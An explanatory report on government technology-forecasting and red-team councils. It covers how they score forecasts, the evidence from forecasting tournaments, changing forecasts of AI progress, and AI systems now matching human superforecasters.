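# Government technology-forecasting and red-team councils: what they do, whether they work, and how to staff them for AI

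## What these councils are and what they are asked to do

A technology-forecasting or red-team council is a government office that studies where a technology is heading, or tests whether official beliefs about it are correct, and reports to the people who make the decisions. The best-known American examples are the Office of Net Assessment, which compared US military strength with that of rivals for the secretary of defense, and the Office of Technology Assessment, which wrote studies for Congress until 1995. Newer offices, including the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), test artificial intelligence models.

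A standing council is a permanent government body with its own staff and a continuing mandate. Its client is the official or legislature that it works for and that can act on its findings.

Governments whose ministries already employ thousands of people may pay a dozen more to think about the 2030s, partly because other officials rarely have time to. Most work towards a budget date, a hearing or a crisis, and can always put off a question about the next decade for another week. When US defense secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the closure of the Office of Net Assessment in March 2025, RSIS, a Singapore research school, objected in *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* (2025) that the loss would turn the Pentagon towards short-term priorities.

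Departments also defend their own programmes. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that Congress had no scientific advice of its own and that its committees relied on "the very scientists who will spend the money" if a programme was approved. The speech appears in the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a history of the agency that Congress founded in 1972.

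Ministries also often lack expertise. Few employ anyone who can work out what growth in chip production implies for power stations. In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, Mahmood (2026) blamed this gap for Washington's failure to foresee how much electricity AI would need. Mahmood argued that the trend was visible by 2022 and that a small team of analysts could have extrapolated it, but no office had the staff, the mandate or the technical capacity. The brief, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, asked Congress to fund such teams. Hindsight also makes the trend look easier to spot than it was, although outside researchers had published the growth curves by 2022. It is much harder to say whether a minister would have believed a government office that repeated their findings.

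### The four jobs

Governments give these bodies four kinds of work, one of which is forecasting. A technology forecast is a dated statement, preferably with a probability, about what a technology will be able to do or how widely people will use it. Forecasters usually start from a base rate, which is how often events of that kind happen, and then look at the particular case. The same office often also does horizon scanning and technology assessment. Horizon scanning is a systematic search for early signs of developments that policymakers have not yet considered. Technology assessment studies a technology's likely effects and the policy options, usually for a legislature.

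Comparison with rivals is called net assessment. It is a long-range study of how the strengths, weaknesses and habits of two or more competitors interact. An intelligence agency may describe a rival's missiles in detail, while a net assessor studies how those missiles would fare against the other side's defences and what each side will build next in response.

A red team is a group assigned to challenge official views by attacking a plan or judgment, often from an adversary's point of view. Some red teams use a structured analytic technique, a written procedure intended to reduce bias, such as scoring each piece of evidence against several hypotheses. AI companies also use "red team" for people who attack or probe an AI system to find harmful behaviour or weak safeguards, which is referred to here as model red-teaming. It belongs with capability evaluation, the testing of what a model can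 do, including dangerous things. Testers apply both mainly to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The two kinds of red team need skills that barely overlap. Someone who can get a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent may have no useful opinion on whether a minister's export policy rests on a false assumption.

The last job is coordinating research funding. The officials who do it seldom control the money. They rank the fields that public funders should favour, look for gaps and duplication, and rely on the budget process to make agencies take notice.

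These councils differ from several other bodies that do similar work. A task force reports once and dissolves, so nobody remains to correct its forecast when the facts change. A regulator can order a company to act, while a council can only advise. Intelligence agencies collect secrets, mostly about foreigners, whereas a council may spend most of its time on published data and its own country's programmes. A think tank is outside government, picks its own questions and has no client who is obliged to read its answers.

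Some of these bodies don't fit neatly into one category. CAISI tests companies' models under voluntary agreements, so it learns some of what a regulator would know but has no regulatory power. The National Academy of Sciences is a private body, but Congress chartered it in 1863 to answer questions from any government department. Each federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) works for a US agency under a long-term contract, but a university, another non-profit or a company runs it.

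### One question through all four jobs

Suppose that in December 2026 a head of government asks, "Will electricity limit AI growth within five years?" The question is too vague for anyone to mark the answer right or wrong. "Limit" might mean that companies pay more for power, wait longer for a grid connection or build abroad. "AI growth" might mean growth in chips, revenue or what the models can do.

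A forecaster would therefore begin by rewriting it. One version might be, "By the end of 2031, will more than a tenth of the AI chips delivered to US data centres be standing idle for lack of power?" The forecaster then has to establish what each available figure counts before projecting a trend from them. In August 2025 the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the US utilities' research body, published *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) with Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in machine learning. According to S&P Global, *Scaling Intelligence* put AI's power demand at about 5 gigawatts and said it could pass 50 by 2030, when AI would take more than 5 percent of US generating capacity. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor.) Epoch AI's *AI energy use* gives about 30 gigawatts for the last quarter of 2025, comparable to the peak demand of New York State,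 but that figure is the installed capacity of AI data centres worldwide.

*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, gives a third estimate. Using data from the chip-tracking firm SemiAnalysis, it argues that over 80 gigawatts of US data centres could come online by 2030 and consume over 800 terawatt-hours a year. But 80 gigawatts running every hour of the year comes to about 700 terawatt-hours. The higher figure implies either well over 80 gigawatts of capacity or some overhead, such as cooling, that the capacity figure leaves out.

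All of this concerns demand, but the question depends on the gap between demand and supply, so the forecaster also has to estimate how fast companies can get turbines, transmission lines and permits. The finished forecast could be two pages long and give a probability, a date, the main reasons and the evidence that would change the probability. Mahmood wanted CAISI to send a quarterly report on AI development and competition to the national security adviser, the director of national intelligence, cabinet secretaries, the National Energy Dominance Council and committee leaders in Congress. An electricity forecast would suit the same readers.

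A defense secretary needs a different document, because a shortage that slows both the United States and China matters less to the Pentagon than a milder one that slows only the United States. The United States leads in computing power, while China leads in energy investment. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 75 percent of the computing power in AI supercomputers is in the United States and 15 percent is in China. Americans for Prosperity's *America's Energy Bottleneck* puts China's energy investment in 2025 at $300 billion more than that of the United States. That figure comes from an advocacy group that blames permitting for American delays, and it covers all energy investment, most of it unrelated to AI. A net assessment would examine how the two advantages interact, including whether plentiful power can make up for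 fewer or less efficient chips, whether American companies could put their chips in friendly countries with spare electricity, and how quickly either side could fix its own weakness. The result would be a long paper with few firm numbers, which the secretary would use to decide where to compete.

The red team would start from what officials already believe. Suppose the energy department accepts the claim in CSIS's *The Rise of "Watt's Law" and Why Power Could Put a Ceiling* that power is "now the significant binding constraint on AI progress". The red team would list what must be true for that claim to hold: chips don't become efficient fast enough to offset their growing number, companies can't generate enough power on their own sites, and neither money nor chips run short first. Then it would build the best opposing case. It could draw on the argument Anson Ho and three colleagues at Epoch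 AI made in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck than people think.

The red team could also learn from an earlier forecast. In 1999 the American coal industry claimed that information technology would need half the nation's electricity by 2020. Senior officials believed the claim, which proved far too high, and developers built power plants that nobody needed. The episode is evidence against relying on trend extrapolation alone. But one false alarm doesn't show how often such forecasts fail, and AI's demand for electricity has already grown a great deal. The red team's memo should reach the energy secretary before the department commits money. Even if power does turn out to be scarce, the memo can be useful, provided the secretary learns from it which assumption the plan depends on.

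The research coordinators produce a list of priorities. In July 2026, for example, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Russell Vought, the budget director, sent agency heads *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (2026), their guidance for the 2028 fiscal year. It asked agencies to favour, among much else, power-system engineering, nuclear fission and a demonstration of commercial fusion power by the mid-2030s. Agencies should take account of the guidance, "as appropriate", in their budget requests. Energy was also a priority the year before, ranking second of five according to the University of Washington's *Trump Administration Releases FY27 Research Priorities Document* (2025).

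Fiscal 2028 doesn't begin until October 2027, and a fusion plant in the mid-2030s would come after the five-year period ends. If the forecasters expect a shortage before 2031, most of the remedy has to come from permits, grid connections and equipment orders, which a research budget hardly affects.

### Ten bodies

Most offices in the table mainly do one of the four jobs. Their sizes are not strictly comparable, because the table gives staff for some, members for others, and money or output where that is the best available measure.

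| Body | Country | Founded | Client | Main job | Approximate size | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Technology Assessment | US | 1972 | Congress | Technology assessment | About 750 publications in all | No funding since 1995; founding law still in force |
| Office of Net Assessment | US | 1973 | Secretary of defense | Comparison with rivals | About 12 staff before closure | Closed March 2025, later restored on a smaller budget |
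| Director, Operational Test and Evaluation | US | 1983 | Secretary of defense, Congress | Challenge, through independent oversight of weapons tests | 46 people after the 2025 cut | Operating, with less capacity |
| President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) | US | 1990 | President | Advice on research policy | Up to 24 members | Operating |
| Strategic Futures Group | US | Report series began 1997 | Director of national intelligence | Forecasting | One main report every four years | Closed August 2025 |
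| Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics, at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) | US | 2019 | Congress | Technology assessment | 49 analysts in 2019, with plans for 140 | Operating |
| UK AISI | UK | 2023 | Technology ministry | Capability evaluation | Over $330 million in total | Operating |
| CAISI | US | 2024 | Secretary of commerce | Capability evaluation, comparison with rivals | 20–30 staff | Operating |
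| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Canada | 2024 | Federal government | AI safety research | $36 million in total | Operating |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Singapore | 2024 | National government | AI safety research | $39 million in total | Operating |

The figures for the four AI institutes are Mahmood's, and the funding figures are totals, not annual budgets. The figure of a dozen staff at the Office of Net Assessment, which also had about $20 million a year for research, comes from *The Pentagon's Endangered Brain Trust* (2025), an article from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank. The office's status is somewhat unclear. Hegseth brought it back in reduced form in October 2025, but the Department of Defense's August 2026 list of senior posts (Department of Defense, 2026) still showed the office and its directorship as abolished.

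PCAST fits the definition of a standing council only loosely, because its members have other jobs. Under the order in the Federal Register (2025), most of them must come from outside the federal government. President Trump appointed 13 in March 2026, and MeriTalk's *Trump Names Tech Executives to PCAST to Shape Federal Tech Science Policy* lists the heads of Nvidia, Meta and AMD among them. Also on the list are Jacob DeWitte, who runs a nuclear reactor company, and Bob Mumgaard, who runs a fusion company. Both men know far more about power supply than most officials, but they would also profit if the president concluded that electricity was about to run short. Senator Bartlett complained of a similar problem in 1963.

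### Three tests

Three questions serve to judge all these bodies: was the analysis right, did anyone use it, and did the body survive?

The first question is easiest to answer for forecasts with dates and probabilities. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probabilities and the outcomes, where lower is better. Comparisons and challenges can rarely be scored so exactly, and admirers tend to remember the successes. CNAS credited the Office of Net Assessment with recognizing in the 1990s that China meant to overturn the US-led order, when few in Washington were worried. That is one correct judgment from five decades of work, so it is little evidence of the office's average accuracy.

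Evidence that a council's work was used has to be a decision that came out differently, or at least records linking the analysis to the decision. Praise and download counts are poor substitutes. Influence on research priorities is relatively easy to trace because agencies' later budget requests can be checked against the council's advice. A red team's influence can be nearly invisible, especially when a minister quietly drops a bad plan.

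Whether a council survives is easy to check, but it can mislead readers about the quality of the council's work. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) closed its Strategic Futures Group, which produced the Global Trends reports. In its *Fact Sheet*, ODNI justified the closure by accusing the group of pushing a partisan agenda and breaking professional standards in its latest draft. Paul Pillar, in *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*, a column carried by QOSHE, credited the group's reports with flagging the possibility of a global pandemic. The closure alone doesn't show who was right about the quality of the work. Similarly, an office may last a long time only because it never annoyed its client.

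An office can also stay open without the staff to do its job. Hegseth's 2025 order cut the Pentagon's weapons-testing office to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader (Air Force Times, *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader*). In 2026 the GAO, Congress's auditor, reported in *Weapon Systems Testing* that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes.

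## Forecasting a technology and scoring the forecast

Most official forecasts come in words, and readers take the same words to mean different things. In 1961 American military reviewers put the Bay of Pigs invasion's chance of success at about 30 percent, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy in writing only that the plan had "a fair chance". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the underlying report, thought people would read this as "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable. A number would have prevented the misunderstanding, and with enough numbers on file, someone could also have checked how often plans rated at 30 percent succeeded.

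### Turning a worry into a question

A probability is useful only if somebody can later settle the question it answers. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a workshop on whether the US government will take over the development of advanced AI. The organisers first defined "advanced AI" as a system that makes leading research teams ten times faster at improving AI algorithms, and called it AIR-10. In an ideal test, some teams would work for ten weeks without recent AI, others would work for one week with the new system, and judges who didn't know which was which would compare the results. If nobody runs such a test, a panel of experts decides whether the system qualifies.

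They also defined a government-led project as one in which the government decides whether and when development starts or stops, and acquires the finished model. A company's training run doesn't qualify if the company keeps the model, even if the president gets daily reports on the run and could halt it. Participants then estimated the probability that a government-led project would produce the first AIR-10 system, assuming someone in the United States builds one by 2035.

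Strict definitions can exclude cases that a question was meant to cover. If the government seized a company's finished system, most people would say it had taken over advanced AI, yet the answer to the workshop's question would be "no". The electricity question in the previous section has a similar gap. It counts chips standing idle for lack of power, but companies that expect a shortage may never order them. A council would do better to write several questions about the same concern, including one on waiting times for grid connections, and to be suspicious if the answers conflict.

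### Reaching a probability

The next step is to choose a base rate. The workshop's organisers listed 35 past American innovations and recorded whether the government had led each one. It had led 78 percent of the megaprojects, 40 percent of the general-purpose technologies and 23 percent of the earlier AI developments. Advanced AI arguably belongs to all three classes, and there is no formula for choosing among them. With so few cases, moving one innovation to another class can also change a percentage noticeably. The list still gives a starting range of roughly a quarter to three-quarters, which makes an initial estimate of 2 percent hard to defend.

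Forecasters extend a trend when a quantity changes fairly smoothly. EPRI forecasts that AI's power demand could rise tenfold between 2025 and 2030, which implies growth of about 58 percent a year. A forecaster can then check whether demand has grown that fast before and ask how long suppliers of turbines and transformers could keep up.

The starting figure also affects a forecast's accuracy. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey in which 421 people forecast AI developments during 2025. The survey gave the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as $4.7 billion, but OpenAI's part of that figure dated from August 2024. By the end of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year. Tripling the old figure gives about $14 billion and tripling the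 newer one gives about $19 billion, but the companies reached $30.4 billion. For someone who tripled the old figure, the outdated starting point accounts for about a third of the error and unexpectedly fast growth for the rest.

A trend also has to connect to the event the client cares about. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of coding tasks they can complete. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, at first extrapolated that length to predict when AI would take over programming. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that nobody knew what task length would amount to full automation, or whether any would. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up AI companies' own engineers, which is closer to the event they are predicting but harder to measure.

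Forecasters then pool several people's judgments, because individual errors partly cancel out. In the Delphi method, which RAND Corporation researchers devised in the 1950s, experts give separate estimates, read an anonymous summary of the others' answers and reasons, and revise over several rounds. The AIR-10 workshop used a variant called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which doesn't push participants towards a consensus. Six professional forecasters and five policy experts spent three hours on it. Their estimates averaged 34 percent (28 for the forecasters and 40 for the experts), and the average 90 percent confidence interval ran from 11 to 61 percent. Discussion changed the estimates very little, and first estimates accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in final ones. Perhaps the participants already knew the arguments, but a simple survey would have produced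 nearly the same figure with much less effort.

A plain average counts every forecaster equally. Weighted averages give more weight to people with better records, and some also push the result away from 50 percent, because each person usually has only part of the evidence. If several people with different evidence all say 70 percent, their combined evidence probably justifies a higher figure. One common formula replaces the average *p* with *p*ᵃ / (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ). With *a* set at 2, an average of 70 percent becomes about 84. If the forecasters all rely on the same source, however, the adjustment only makes the combined forecast overconfident.

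Prediction markets combine traders' judgments into a price. A contract pays a dollar if the event happens, so a price of 34 cents implies a probability of about 34 percent. Traders who think the price is wrong can profit by correcting it. Few people want to tie up money for ten years to correct a small error, so markets work better for questions that resolve soon.

The last step is to update the forecast when new evidence arrives. Suppose a forecaster gives the electricity shortage a 20 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 4. A large grid operator then stops accepting new data centres. The forecaster judges this news three times as likely if a shortage is coming as if one isn't, and multiplies the odds by three, which gives 3 to 4, or about 43 percent. The factor of three is a judgment, but a colleague can dispute it once it is written down.

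### Keeping score

The Brier score for a set of yes-or-no questions is

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ(*p*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)²

where *N* is the number of questions, *p*ᵢ is the probability given to question *i*, and *o*ᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The table scores two imaginary forecasters on three imaginary questions, all with a deadline one year ahead.

| Question | Outcome | Forecaster A | A's squared error | Forecaster B | B's squared error |
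|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a large grid operator suspend new data-centre connections? | Yes (1) | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| Will AI chip deliveries fall? | No (0) | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Will an AI company buy a nuclear plant? | No (0) | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| **Brier score** | | | **0.18** | | **0.11** |

Both forecasters did better than the 0.25 that someone would score by answering 50 percent every time, and B did better than A. But A's confident mistake about the nuclear plant accounts for nine-tenths of A's total penalty. On the first two questions alone, A did much better, scoring 0.025 to B's 0.09. Three questions are too few to show who is more skilled, so serious tests use hundreds.

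Squaring the error also rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 70 percent chance expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying so and 0.30 for saying 100 percent.

Scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare, since easy questions produce low scores. The scale also varies, because Brier's original version adds the squared error on the "no" side. This doubles the score, so a forecaster who always answers 50 percent gets 0.5. Researchers often report two components of accuracy separately. Calibration means that events a forecaster rates at 70 percent happen about 70 percent of the time. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. A weather service that announced the annual average chance of rain every morning would have perfect calibration and no discrimination.

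### Results at about a year

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran the largest test of these methods, a forecasting tournament held from 2011 to 2015. Five teams from universities and industry competed, and they recruited thousands of volunteers. According to *ACE Forecasting*, a US government case study, participants answered about 100 questions a year on political, social and economic events. Each day the teams sent their probabilities to an independent evaluator, who used the unweighted average of a separate group's forecasts as the benchmark. The research group AI Impacts reports in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* that the questions generally concerned events more than a month but less than a year away, and that the organisers chose questions for which a reasonable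 probability lay between 10 and 90 percent.

The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won the tournament. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) reports that its best pooling methods gave the correct outcome a probability above 50 percent in 86.2 percent of daily forecasts. That figure includes the last days before each deadline, when many answers had become fairly obvious, so the comparison with the benchmark group is better evidence of skill.

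*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) examined what made forecasters accurate, using more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 participants made about 199 events over two years. Accurate forecasters tended to stay accurate. They scored higher on tests of reasoning and political knowledge, were more open-minded and revised their forecasts more often. Training in probability and working in teams also improved accuracy. The volunteers already knew more about politics than the general public, so a ministry shouldn't expect the same results from staff chosen only because they are available. The project put its most accurate participants into teams and called them superforecasters, a name that later studies have kept.

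There is weaker evidence for the claim, often made by admirers, that these superforecasters beat professional analysts who had access to classified information. The usual comparison is between the project's surveys, which included ordinary participants, and an internal prediction market for intelligence staff. The two groups therefore differed in forecasting method as well as in access to classified information.

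A second dispute concerns whether that internal market was more accurate than the agencies' written reports. Stastny and Lehner concluded in 2018 that it was. The reports seldom gave numbers, so Stastny and Lehner had analysts read them and estimate the probabilities they implied. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, a reply, pointed out that the analysts' own forecasts were as accurate as the market's. The probabilities the analysts attributed to the reports also correlated strongly with their own forecasts, so the study may have measured the analysts' judgment as much as the reports' accuracy.

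Canada has better evidence of how accurately working analysts forecast. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) compared 1,514 forecasts from intelligence reports with what happened. According to *Researchers measure accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Yirka, 2014), the reports came from two teams covering the Middle East and Africa at the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which advises Canada's leaders and where Barnes had worked. The researchers could score the forecasts because particular words stood for particular probabilities. In an example from the Canadian magazine *Policy Options*, an analyst called it "very unlikely", or 1 in 10, that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months.

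Calibration and discrimination were both very good, and senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones. The main fault was underconfidence. When analysts said "likely", they could often have said "almost certain". Underconfidence is safer for a policymaker than overconfidence, but it still hides useful information. The analysts chose what to forecast, and many of their questions were easy, so their results aren't comparable with IARPA's.

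Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, extended the work to 3,622 forecasts and again found good calibration and underconfidence. They could score only 2,013 of those forecasts because the rest were too vague to turn into numbers, even though the service cared about measurement. Most intelligence organisations never check the accuracy of their forecasts, according to *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021).

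### Why one year says little about ten

Suppose one forecaster expects AI's electricity use to grow by 40 percent a year and another expects 60 percent. Their estimates for the end of the first year differ by about 14 percent, which errors in the data could easily hide. The first predicts a 29-fold increase over ten years, and the second predicts a 110-fold increase.

Forecasting over longer horizons also takes different skills. Over six months, most governments stay in office and most borders don't move, so a forecaster can do well by favouring the status quo and reading the news carefully. Tournament scoring also rewards people for revising their forecasts as the deadline approaches, but a council that has to advise on a power station today can't wait until year nine to revise its forecast.

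The other difficulty is that long-range forecasts provide little feedback. Someone who answers 100 one-year questions every year has 1,000 results after a decade. Someone who answers 100 ten-year questions has to wait a decade for most of the results, and those results will be related. If AI progress stalls in the third year, dozens of forecasts may fail for that one reason, so the 100 questions amount to far fewer than 100 independent tests.

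Researchers have instead scored old forecasts. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel assess 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had predicted in 1967 for the rest of the century. The panel judged that fewer than half had arrived on time, but about 80 percent of those in computing and communications had. Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only method and time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts with shorter horizons were more accurate. Quantitative methods were best at predicting when something would happen, and experts were best at predicting whether it would happen at all. A council could reasonably ask experts which events to expect and use trend data to estimate the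 dates.

Old forecasts seldom came with probabilities, so these studies depend on someone's reading of what the forecaster meant. Tetlock and colleagues (2023) had clearer forecasts to work with, which they had collected in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists on the spread of nuclear weapons but not on changes to national borders. Both subjects change slowly, which makes them easier to forecast than AI. The workshop paper on AIR-10 cites some evidence that Delphi panels can be accurate over decades, and rightly calls it limited. Nobody has yet shown that superforecasters, or anyone else, can reliably predict a fast-moving technology ten years ahead.

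### Government platforms and Global Trends

Britain launched Cosmic Bazaar, an internal forecasting site, in April 2020 to try to make scored forecasting part of ordinary government work. A year later, *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar*, an article in The Economist, reported more than 10,000 forecasts by 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries. About 200 of them forecast regularly. Forecasters could use only public information, and the site ranked them by accuracy. These figures show that officials will take part, but not how accurate the forecasts were or whether any minister acted on one.

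The Global Trends reports, America's best-known long-range forecasts, came from the National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments that draw on all the US intelligence agencies. Each report looked 15 to 20 years ahead and described developments that policymakers might face, often through scenarios, which the UK Government Office for Science has also used for AI. When such a report mentions a possible pandemic without giving a date or probability, the forecast can hardly be wrong, and nobody can calculate its Brier score. The reports were better suited to helping planners imagine a wider range of possibilities than to predicting what would happen.

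The series ended when Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, closed the Strategic Futures Group in August 2025. Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025) reported that the wider reorganisation would leave her office with about 1,300 staff, down from nearly 2,000 in February, and would merge several other units into the National Intelligence Council. ODNI accused the group of partisanship and complained that the draft of the 2025 report ran counter to the president's national security priorities. That is a strange objection to a forecast, since an accurate one could also run counter to those priorities. In Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*, former officials point to the draft's warnings about climate change, which clashed with the administration's support for fossil fuels. The draft wasn't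 published, so outsiders can't judge its quality.

### Forecasts of AI

Panels of strong forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on MATH, a set of competition problems. They expected the best model to solve about 13 percent by mid-2022, and it solved 50 percent.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies prediction methods, brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts for a tournament on risks to humanity. The follow-up paper, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), reports that the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, so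 the Brier penalties are 0.95 and 0.84, out of a maximum of 1. This is only one question, but on several AI benchmarks in the same tournament the superforecasters also gave lower odds than the experts did to the scores that models achieved. The superforecasters' usual caution about dramatic change works well in politics but seems to have hurt their accuracy here.

The 421 people in the 2025 survey did better at forecasting benchmark results. Most worked in or had studied AI, and half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to outdo human workers at every task.

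| Subject | Starting point | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
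| Combined revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The respondents, who were more bullish than almost anyone, missed by the most on revenue. They also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models: 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for autonomy, and 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. The respondents' Brier score on these three questions was 0.26, slightly worse than if they had said 50 percent each time. Most of the error comes from the last category, where they underestimated how much AI could help a non-expert. Epoch AI notes that superforecasters and biologists had made the same mistake in an earlier study.

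These results suggest that forecasters have learned to extrapolate benchmark scores but still struggle to predict what the scores will mean in practice. People who expected human-level AI before 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later, so their one-year accuracy doesn't show which group is right about the longer run.

The AI Futures Project offers an unusually complete record of forecasters changing their minds. Its *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, described superhuman AI arriving in 2027. In a later note, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) explained that 2027 was their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. A median can fall after the most likely year because a forecast can still give more than half of its probability to later years. Newspapers nevertheless treated 2027 as a firm prediction.

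In early 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AGI, meaning AI that beats top human experts at virtually everything, was about 2050, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. By the end of 2022 his median was 2027. In February 2025 it was 2028, and in January 2026 it was December 2030. Eli Lifland's median moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, and then to 2035. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75 percent.

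Then the forecast dates began to move earlier again. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). The August update shortened the forecasts slightly. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues shortened them drastically in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They all now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, and they give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

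Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of such a large speed-up by November below 4 percent. That forecast looks badly wrong, but this isn't settled yet, because METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true overall rate were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one.

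Forecasters who update on evidence have to revise in both directions, and few government bodies have published anything as candid. But the forecast dates moved about three years later during 2025 and most of the way back in 2026. A minister who had built a ten-year plan around any one of them would have had to rewrite it within months. The latest forecast can at least be checked soon, by January 2028.

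### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now match top human forecasters on the kind of short-range questions that IARPA used. The Forecasting Research Institute tracks this with ForecastBench, a test of questions whose answers nobody knows when the systems respond. In an early round, human experts clearly beat every model. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for the superforecasters. A later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, projected parity for November 2026.

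It came sooner, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026), which found several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for recent information, breaks each question into smaller ones and pools the answers of several models. It also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms, which often concern one-off events where looking up a base rate isn't enough.

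However, the human scores on ForecastBench date from 2024, and the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with answers to newer questions. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, superforecasters objected to this comparison. They also said that many questions reward access to data more than judgment, and that with new systems entering every two weeks, one would eventually win by luck. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells human forecasts, but the objections are reasonable.

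The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids relying on old human scores by putting the same questions to people and AI systems in the same season. It compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots, on a scale where zero means equal accuracy and a negative number means the bots did worse. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026, over 99 shared questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the latest figure as −0.26, a gap far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Pooling helped the bots up to a point, but a team of all 274 scored −12.08 because the weak ones lowered the average.

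De Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, in another Metaculus contest in August. A year earlier, de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had thought that AI couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

Live contests like these are stronger evidence than tests on past events, because the outcomes aren't known when the forecasts are made. In a test on past events, a model may already have seen the answer in its training data or may find it through a search engine. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, found that such leaks and small samples had undermined earlier claims of parity.

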